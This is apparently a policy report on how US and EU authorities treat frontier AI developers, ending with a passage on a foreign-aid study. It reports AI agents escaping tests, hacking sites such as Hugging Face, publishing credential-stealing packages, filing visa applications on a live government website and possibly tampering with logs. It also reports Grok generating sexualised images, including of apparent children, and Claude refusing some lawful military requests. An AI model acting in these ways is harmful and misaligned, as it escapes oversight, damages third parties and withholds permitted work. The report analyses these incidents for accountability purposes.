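The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, leaders of both companies under investigation signed a safety agreement with the president at the White House. The one-page document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't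 sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and to ensure they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

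The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally" binding. It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The accord became somewhat more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

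These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge and could give the FTC something to enforce. If a company told customers in February that an outside auditor had reviewed its controls when it had never hired one, the statement would be deceptive in the same way as a false privacy policy. The accord's board committee closely resembles the one in Facebook's 2019 order, but Facebook faces penalties for ignoring its order.

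### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

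Trump didn't say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Clayton can coordinate agencies, summon companies to meetings and criticise them in public, but directing the intelligence agencies gives him no power to fine a developer. His colleagues hold the legal powers, since Ferguson's agency can subpoena a company and Michael's department can stop buying from one.

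The group's first action concerned Anthropic. A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, none of which were processed, and Anthropic reported this to the government. The group's leaders called the incidents Anthropic reported "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and told it to inform and help everyone affected. They also told all AI companies to report incidents immediately, and said this was "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that their statement gave no penalty for failing to report. A week later, three federal agencies published incident practices that were explicitly voluntary, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

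Anthropic received a public scolding and no known penalty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton gave the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The reaction can't be compared directly with the one OpenAI received after disclosing in September that its models had interacted unexpectedly with websites of two other federal agencies, because the group didn't exist yet. The group's response to the next such report from a company on better terms with the administration would be a fairer test of whether Anthropic was treated harshly.

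Other changes have brought federal oversight closer to the White House. The government's testing centre for AI models has been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which cites two unnamed former officials. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear officials could soften its findings to please the industry, while others think being close to the president could raise its funding above the current $10 million a year.

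The Justice Department also created an AI task force in the autumn. The task force asks federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The stated purpose is to coordinate cases, and central review can make treatment more consistent. It also gives political appointees a chance to stop a case before the public hears of it, and a count of sanctions would not include such a case.

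### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the military's classified networks, and had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. Its terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use", and the company refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

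Hegseth signed the formal determination four days later. In it, he found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure than removal was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

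Officials said they couldn't rely on a model whose maker decided which lawful tasks it would perform. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary that supports the ban, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The concern has some merit, because a commander can't easily plan around software that may refuse to work.

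Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on military AI. It challenged the department's use of two different laws, in two courts, with opposite results:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
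| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, District of Columbia |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by 2–1 |
| Government's motive | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not its public advocacy |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The appeals court said that under the broader law the question was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both judges in the majority were Trump nominees. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who was nominated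 by an earlier Republican president, wrote that the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it. Every frontier developer does this, for example to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons, and safety frameworks often require it. An official would still have to find a security risk that no milder measure could address, but because the conduct is so common, the law leaves officials a lot of room to choose which developer to exclude.

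### Evidence of retaliation

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is probably the best available test of the Pentagon's motive. On the day of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's main political fund in 2025. To critics, the Pentagon seemed to have favored a friendly company by accepting limits it had refused from Anthropic.

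But the two companies' terms may have differed in the way that mattered to the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law for the limits, while Anthropic wanted its own limits to apply even where the law allowed more. Reading both contracts in full would show whether OpenAI could veto anything that Anthropic couldn't. If the restrictions were the same in practice, retaliation would be a much more likely explanation.

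The sequence of events slightly favours the critics, because the public announcement came before the formal finding. Hegseth had also threatened to use an emergency production law to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms, which is hard to reconcile with calling Claude a danger to military systems. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude fit poorly with his finding of an urgent threat, though replacing software on classified networks takes time. The department's case would be stronger if memos from before the quarrel recorded specific failures by Claude, and Anthropic's would be stronger if messages discussed punishing Amodei for his public statements.

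If the Pentagon only wanted a model that followed its instructions, it could have cancelled the contract and bought a different model. Barring contractors from using Claude in military work needs a further reason, such as the risk that a weapon's software depends on a model that might refuse a task. That risk is smaller when a contractor uses Claude to draft invoices.

### Contracts as a sanction

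Standard federal contracts let an agency end the work without proving a violation whenever this is in the government's interest, as long as it pays for the work already done. For the developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in yearly revenue, losing a $200 million contract would cost up to 1% of a year's revenue. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be 0.005% of that revenue, and the attorney general would first have to win in court.

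In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally bars a government from ending a contractor's work because of what the contractor said. The government still wins if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway. In a dispute like Anthropic's, it is hard for either side to show whether the government acted because of the company's public position or its contract terms, since the two were the same.

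Anthropic lost its contract for keeping a safety commitment about how its model would be used, whereas enforcement ordinarily punishes developers for breaking their commitments. Other developers now have a reason to avoid commitments that a large customer might dislike, or to word them so that they can be dropped quickly.

Friendship with the president doesn't make contracts safe either. When Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, Trump suggested saving money by terminating the government contracts of Musk's companies. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. The government's need for his rockets protected Musk more reliably than the president's goodwill.

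### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying users, and a few days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

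Officials reacted very differently:

| Authority | What it did in January 2026 | Power it was using |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Announced on 12 January that it would put Grok on its networks | Purchasing |
| Justice Department | Said it would prosecute people who make or possess child abuse images | Criminal law |
| FTC | Announced no case | Could have used section 5 |
| California attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition |
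| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its records on Grok, then opened formal proceedings on 26 January | Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6% of yearly worldwide turnover |

California demanded that xAI confirm within five days that it was acting. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the same act, and US officials had called that fine an assault on an American company.

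Hegseth said he wanted leading models on every military network, without restrictions that hindered lawful use. Advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok across the federal government, arguing that such a poorly controlled model was unfit for official work. Grok had already praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025, six days before the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

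This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Claude. If unpredictable behaviour makes a model a supply chain risk, Grok's record warranted at least the same review. Officials could answer that they were worried about refusals, which Grok's maker had agreed not to build in for lawful military uses. They could also say that a public chatbot's image tool has little to do with software on a closed network. Test results for both models on the same military tasks, or a record of any review the department carried out before deploying Grok, would show whether reliability drove the decisions.

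The FTC's silence can be explained without favouritism. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty, but it took effect only on 19 May 2026, four months after the scandal. The agency also keeps most investigations secret, so it may have opened one.

The FTC had other options in January. It could have treated xAI's acceptable use policy as a promise the company had broken, or called the image tool unfair. It could also have asked whether its 2022 order against X applied, although that order covers privacy and data security and may not reach edited photographs. The agency's files would show whether staff proposed any of this and whether leaders turned them down for legal or political reasons. Comparing how the FTC has handled removal complaints about X and other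 platforms since May 2026 would be a more practical test, because it wouldn't require leaked files.

California and the Commission aren't neutral benchmarks, since Rob Bonta is a Democrat and Musk had campaigned against Democrats and insulted European officials. But both had specific laws in force in January, and the harm was severe and very public, so they had good reason to act against any company. Republican attorneys general also joined Democrats in a letter to xAI that month, so partisan hostility is unlikely to explain the states' reaction as a whole.

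### Cases that cut the other way

The federal government has not always rewarded its friends and punished its enemies. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI as well as Anthropic, despite Brockman's donation and OpenAI's military contract. In September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots. The law on intimate images that Trump signed also applies to Musk's platform.

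The administration also hasn't shut Anthropic out. Amodei signed the accord four days after his company lost in the appeals court, and the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Perhaps officials who deal with cybersecurity want its cooperation whatever Pentagon officials think of it. The government's treatment of Anthropic and xAI differs most at the Pentagon, where officials can act on their preferences without first proving a violation, and much less at the FTC, which has to build a legal case.

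Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November 2026 elections. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration. A new federal safety law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so before 2029 Congress is more likely to change enforcement through hearings and conditions on agency budgets than through a statute he opposes.

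## The European Commission's first months of enforcement

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had only asked questions. Its AI Office had sent at least two sets to OpenAI and Anthropic and had written to dozens of other companies. The Commission had announced no fine, corrective order or finding of a breach under these rules.

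### The first requests

Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer who represents providers, so he probably saw the letters. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests, so the date of 29 August given by Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, can't be right. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

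The Commission sent two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one asked how providers protect their models and monitor them after release, and whether independent outsiders evaluate them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties.

The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their models' training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. (AFP and Borak give the same number for all the requests, so the total is uncertain.) Outsiders can check only the first of these criteria, by looking for a summary online. But a missing summary isn't always a violation, because companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

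The Commission has published no such rule for the safety questions. Virkkunen has said only that they went to the largest companies.

### Questions about the agent incidents

On 31 July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting.

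It is unclear when the Commission sent these requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them on 9 October, the day the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on models escaping control. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin soon afterwards match the August safety questions: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Some of the October reports may therefore describe letters the companies had received weeks earlier.

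The next round is better documented. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the AI Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the AI Safety Index, publishes the newsletter.

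| Date in 2026 | Step | Companies publicly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials confirm talks about the incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 24 August | First requests, on safety and on training data | None |
| 9–14 October | Reports of requests following the incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 6 November | Further questions about the incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 24 November | The Commission receives replies | OpenAI, Anthropic |

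The date of the replies comes from KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a French technology site.

AFP describes requests for information as a step before an investigation, though some headlines have called this an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

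### What a wrong answer can cost

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. EU law often distinguishes a simple request from one the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq explains the difference for AI systems (products built on a model) that the AI Office supervises. A company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission made the request by decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete reply.

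Providers of the models themselves face a stricter rule in Mondaq's account:

| Type of request | Is silence safe? | Answers that can bring a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system | Yes | Incorrect or misleading |
| Request by decision about an AI system | No | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Request to the provider of a general-purpose model | No | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |

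Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, likewise says that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request. The August letters are therefore probably not optional despite the word "simple", though a provider that ignored one could argue that the title misled it.

How the rules treat incomplete answers matters most for the November questions. Suppose a company's agents have escaped 12 times, and it accurately describes nine escapes without saying whether there were more. Under the rule for models, it could be fined for the omission alone, whereas under a simple request about an AI system, it could be fined only if the omission made the answer misleading.

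However, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Virkkunen told reporters that developers sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. A company that missed three escapes because it kept poor logs might still be negligent, but it would have a better excuse if it had kept good logs and an agent had tampered with them.

The maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for a breach of the main safety duties, which is $600 million for the developer in the earlier example. A developer could therefore be fined far more for lying about a minor incident than for the incident itself.

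### Signers and non-signers

The Commission had said that companies signing its Code of Practice could expect more trust and that others might get more requests. Public information doesn't show this happening. The only companies known to have received questions about their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole Code.

Google, which signed, and Meta, which refused, also had incidents. Virkkunen mentioned both companies to the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but neither is publicly known to have received such questions. Since both were apparently left out, signing doesn't explain which companies the Commission questioned. The seriousness of the known incidents explains it better, at least for OpenAI.

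xAI is harder to classify because it signed only the safety and security chapter. It should count as a signer for the safety questions and as a non-signer for the copyright ones. Virkkunen isn't reported to have named it among the companies with incidents.

Signing the Code may even attract scrutiny. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signers follow the Code. The Commission can check OpenAI's conduct against specific measures that OpenAI accepted, whereas with Meta it first has to establish what the Act's more general duties require.

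In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic hadn't got that far, according to the US radio station KFGO. Despite this early cooperation, OpenAI received questions about its incidents six months later, as did Anthropic.

Signers may still have had an indirect advantage in the copyright requests, because these went only to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks. According to a Commission text reproduced by EUbusiness, the AI Office promised to work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code, in the first year of the rules. If signing made it easier to join the talks, it also made a formal request less likely. Testing this would require a list of participants, which the Commission hasn't published.

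The same secrecy makes it impossible to judge the August safety requests. The AI Office may have sent them to every large developer, including Meta. Or it may have left Meta out to avoid a fight with a company that rejects the Code, or singled Meta out for harder questions. The public announcement would have been the same in all three cases.

The Commission has some reason to be discreet, since publicity can hurt a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. But it often announces which companies it has questioned under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Virkkunen also named OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the best-known incidents, while others stayed anonymous. The Commission could publish its selection rule and the number of non-signers it questioned. Readers might guess the names, since there are so few large non-signers, but they could then also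 check whether the Commission had followed its rule.

### Whether to punish early

Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". That period ends between early November 2026 and early February 2027.

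A second letter followed in November, this time to the European Council, made up of the heads of the EU's governments. Three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed it. Uuk reports that the signatories asked the EU to follow up the requests with the "full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and said the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

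The European Commission says it still prefers to start with talks, even though its formal enforcement powers began in August. It calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" because they let it assess compliance and clear up questions while a company is still improving its practices. It may use its formal powers where these talks aren't sufficient.

The autumn requests fit this policy, since the AI Office sent formal questions after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The lack of a fine after four months is also weak evidence of leniency, because such cases can take much longer. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to impose the €120 million fine.

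A stronger objection to dialogue is that it happens in private. If the AI Office persuades one company in a meeting to fix a problem but sends another a formal request over the same problem, outsiders will see only the second case. Dialogue can therefore improve safety and still hide uneven treatment. The early penalties the letter writers want would leave more of a public record, but they could make developers more guarded in the talks where the AI Office has learned much of what it knows.

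Staffing limits both approaches. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. With more than 30 copyright requests, each member of the compliance team would have roughly one company to follow on copyright alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Touzet wants the existing staff to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would be a sensible use of their time, but those providers would then receive more requests even if smaller ones behaved equally badly.

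### Pressure from Washington

President Trump objects to European enforcement against American companies in general. Soares reports that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and this one was about a quarter of 1% of the parent company's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. A fine near the AI Act's 3% maximum would presumably provoke a stronger reaction.

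The Commission has answered such threats by asserting its right to regulate its own market. A spokesperson called this a sovereign right in August 2025, when Trump threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. On AI, Virkkunen has said publicly that the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

There is one fairly clear sign that trade pressure can slow the Commission down. In September 2025 it postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports at the time. It imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, later the same week. The pressure evidently affected the date, but outsiders can't tell whether it also affected the amount.

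For frontier models, the evidence of softening is weaker. The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, including some duties for high-risk systems that now start in December 2027, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the AI Office used them to send letters within about three weeks. According to Borak, the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, which counts against Trump's complaint that the EU targets American firms. But sending a letter carries little risk for the Commission, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a much better test of whether it will accept a dispute with Washington.

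The AI Office received the companies' replies only on 24 November and needs time to read them, so a delay in those proceedings until January would not by itself show that Trump caused it. It would be much stronger evidence if the office's staff had recommended opening a case and commissioners had held it back during trade talks.

Trade pressure also can't easily explain why the Commission would treat two American developers differently. A tariff threat makes it politically riskier to act against any American developer. The threat could make the Commission softer on OpenAI than on the French developer Mistral, but it gives no obvious reason to question Anthropic and spare Meta, unless Washington defends some companies harder than others. Anthropic has been in a legal fight with the Pentagon and OpenAI hasn't, yet the Commission has so far treated them alike.

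The November elections may also have changed how willing the Commission is to enforce the rules. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that Trump's losses will make one easier to reach. The Commission could now be less afraid of retaliation, or more careful not to upset a negotiation.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

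The Act's rule for reporting incidents to the AI Office has a serious gap. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but LawAI points out that lawmakers wrote the definition of that term for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

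The attack on Hugging Face could plausibly count only as harm to property, but property here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Read literally, the rules therefore did not require OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the year, although OpenAI did so.

The Commission has tried to close this gap through guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. One example they give is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which LawAI reads as a sign that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice has similar wording. But the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and Meta, unlike OpenAI, hasn't signed the Code. Meta could therefore defend the literal reading more easily than OpenAI could after an identical incident.

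The Act has a second gap for models that a company uses only internally, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a proper report then had to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had been the only one involved, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

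Besides the dispute over reporting, the attacks raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during a test, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

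Some incidents have already gone unreported. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public repository of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and that the company hasn't said whether it reported its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

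The gap also worsens the disclosure problem described earlier, because a developer that reads the definition broadly gives the AI Office more incidents to ask about. To encourage reporting, LawAI proposes that the AI Office treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor rather than sanction them. It also recommends clearer definitions, reports on near misses that reveal a much greater risk, and a duty to report incidents involving internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU.

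The Code currently says only that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which doesn't protect a company from a fine for a breach the report reveals. The Act also allows European regulators to share such information with their American counterparts, so a company's lawyers may worry about US enforcement when they decide what to tell the AI Office.

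## What studies of foreign aid show about who is punished

The AI cases in California, Washington and Brussels are too few to show whether political closeness or publicity changes what officials do. Foreign aid has a much longer record. Donor governments say they withhold aid from governments that torture or kill their own citizens, and since 1975 US law has nominally barred economic aid to the worst of them. Each donor decides every year how much to give each country, so researchers can compare thousands of decisions about similar abuses.

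For decades, studies of whether donors punish human rights abuses had conflicting results. Some found that abusive governments received less aid, others found no difference, and a few found that certain abusers received more. Selective punishment could explain the conflict. Suppose donors cut aid by 6% to 60% of abusers and raise it by 9% for the other 40%, who are their friends. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that donors ignore human rights.

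Nielsen's *Rewarding Human Rights?* (2013) tested whether donors spare their friends, more heavily punish abuses that hurt them or their allies, and respond to publicity.

### How Nielsen measured abuse, friendship and publicity

Nielsen studied aid from 17 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004. His data had 44,277 observations, each covering one donor's aid to one recipient in one year. He counted only cuts in the aid that donors promised for the future, because the data on suspended payments were too poor.

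His index of abuse covers torture, disappearances, extrajudicial killings and political imprisonment. For each, a country gets no points if it had no recorded cases that year, one point for 1 to 49 cases and two points for 50 or more. The total runs from 0 to 8. A government that tortured 60 people and held one political prisoner would score 3. It would still score 3 if it tortured 6,000 people, because the index gives the same two points for any count of 50 or more.

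He measured friendship by whether the recipient had a military alliance with the donor and by how similarly the two voted in the United Nations. He also identified countries that bordered a donor's ally but were not allies themselves, to test whether donors protect their allies from trouble in neighboring countries. He measured publicity by the number of *New York Times* articles in which "human right" or "human rights" appeared within 25 words of the country's name. He took the logarithm of this number, so a rise from 10 articles to 20 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100.

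Aid also depends on many things besides abuse, so Nielsen's model controls for the recipient's income, population, trade with the donor, colonial past, level of democracy, wars, and aid received the year before.

### The Tobit model

In 59% of the observations, the donor gave no economic aid. A donor that already gives a country nothing can't give less when that country starts torturing more people. Ordinary regression, which fits a straight line through the data, treats this as a lack of reaction and so tends to underestimate how much donors object to abuse.

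A Tobit model deals with this by assuming that each donor has an underlying willingness to give, which can fall below zero even though aid can't:

willingness = a + b × abuse + other factors + chance

aid = willingness if that is above zero, and otherwise zero

Fitting the model means finding the values of a and b that best explain both which countries received nothing and how much the others received. Nielsen measured aid per person in logarithms, so a value of −0.06 for b means that willingness to give aid falls by roughly 6% for each extra point of abuse. Actual aid falls by less on average, perhaps 2.6%, because 59% of the observations had no aid to cut.

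To find out whether friends get different treatment, Nielsen added interaction terms, which let the effect of abuse vary with the relationship. For alliances, the effect of one more point of abuse is

b + c × alliance

where alliance is 1 for an ally and 0 for anyone else. His estimates were about −0.07 for b and 0.095 for c. A country without an alliance therefore loses about 7% of its economic aid, while an ally's aid rises slightly (−0.07 + 0.095 = 0.025).

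### Who lost aid

On average, a one-point increase in abuse cut economic aid (for things like roads, industry and debt relief) by about 6%. Social aid (for things like schools and clinics) fell by an estimated 2%, which is small enough to be due to chance. Aid for human rights and democracy may have risen.

Nielsen argues that donors cut economic aid because governments can most easily divert it to their own purposes and so miss it most. Cutting social aid would mainly hurt the people the government is already mistreating. Donors also bypass the government more often when they give social aid. Private organisations delivered about 35% of social aid projects between 1990 and 2005, compared with about 20% of economic ones, according to the online appendix to Nielsen's *Rewarding Human Rights?* (2012).

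The average cut hides large differences between recipients:

| Recipient | Change in economic aid for one more point of abuse | How well the result survives other models |
|---|---|---|
| Not allied with the donor | −7% | Well |
| Allied with the donor | Slight rise | Fairly well, but unclear in several |
| Borders a donor's ally | −14% | Poorly |
| Always votes with the donor at the UN | +9% | Well in most |
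| Votes with the donor about half the time | −6% | Well in most |
| Never votes with the donor | −22% | Well in most |
| Abuses ignored by the press | −6% | Well |
| Abuses covered very heavily | More than −15% | Same direction, but often too weak to rule out chance |

Suppose two countries each receive $100 million in economic aid, and both go from no recorded torture to more than 50 cases, a rise of two points. If the percentages apply once for each point, the country that always votes with the donor ends up with about $119 million and the one that never does ends up with about $61 million.

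The publicity result implies that each doubling of coverage deepens the cut by about 1.7 percentage points. A few extra articles would therefore matter much more when a country has had little coverage than when it is constantly in the news.

The evidence on whether donors punish abuses that hurt them is mixed. Across all recipients, Nielsen found that the number of refugees made no clear difference to how much donors cut aid over abuses. Among countries that were neither allied with the donor nor bordering one of its allies, a one-point rise in abuse cut aid by 6% if nobody fled and by 15% if the number of refugees was the highest on record. But among countries bordering an ally, where his theory predicts the harshest response, cuts were smaller when there were more refugees. Donors may have feared that deep cuts would drive out even more people, although it isn't clear why this would worry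 them only there.

Nielsen also tested whether donors cut aid out of principle. If they did, donors that had joined more human rights treaties, or treated their own citizens better, should have punished abuse more. He found no sign of this, and donors with more treaties were, if anything, slightly less likely to cut aid. The test isn't very powerful for donors' treatment of their own citizens, because all 17 had fairly similar records.

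### How firm the results are

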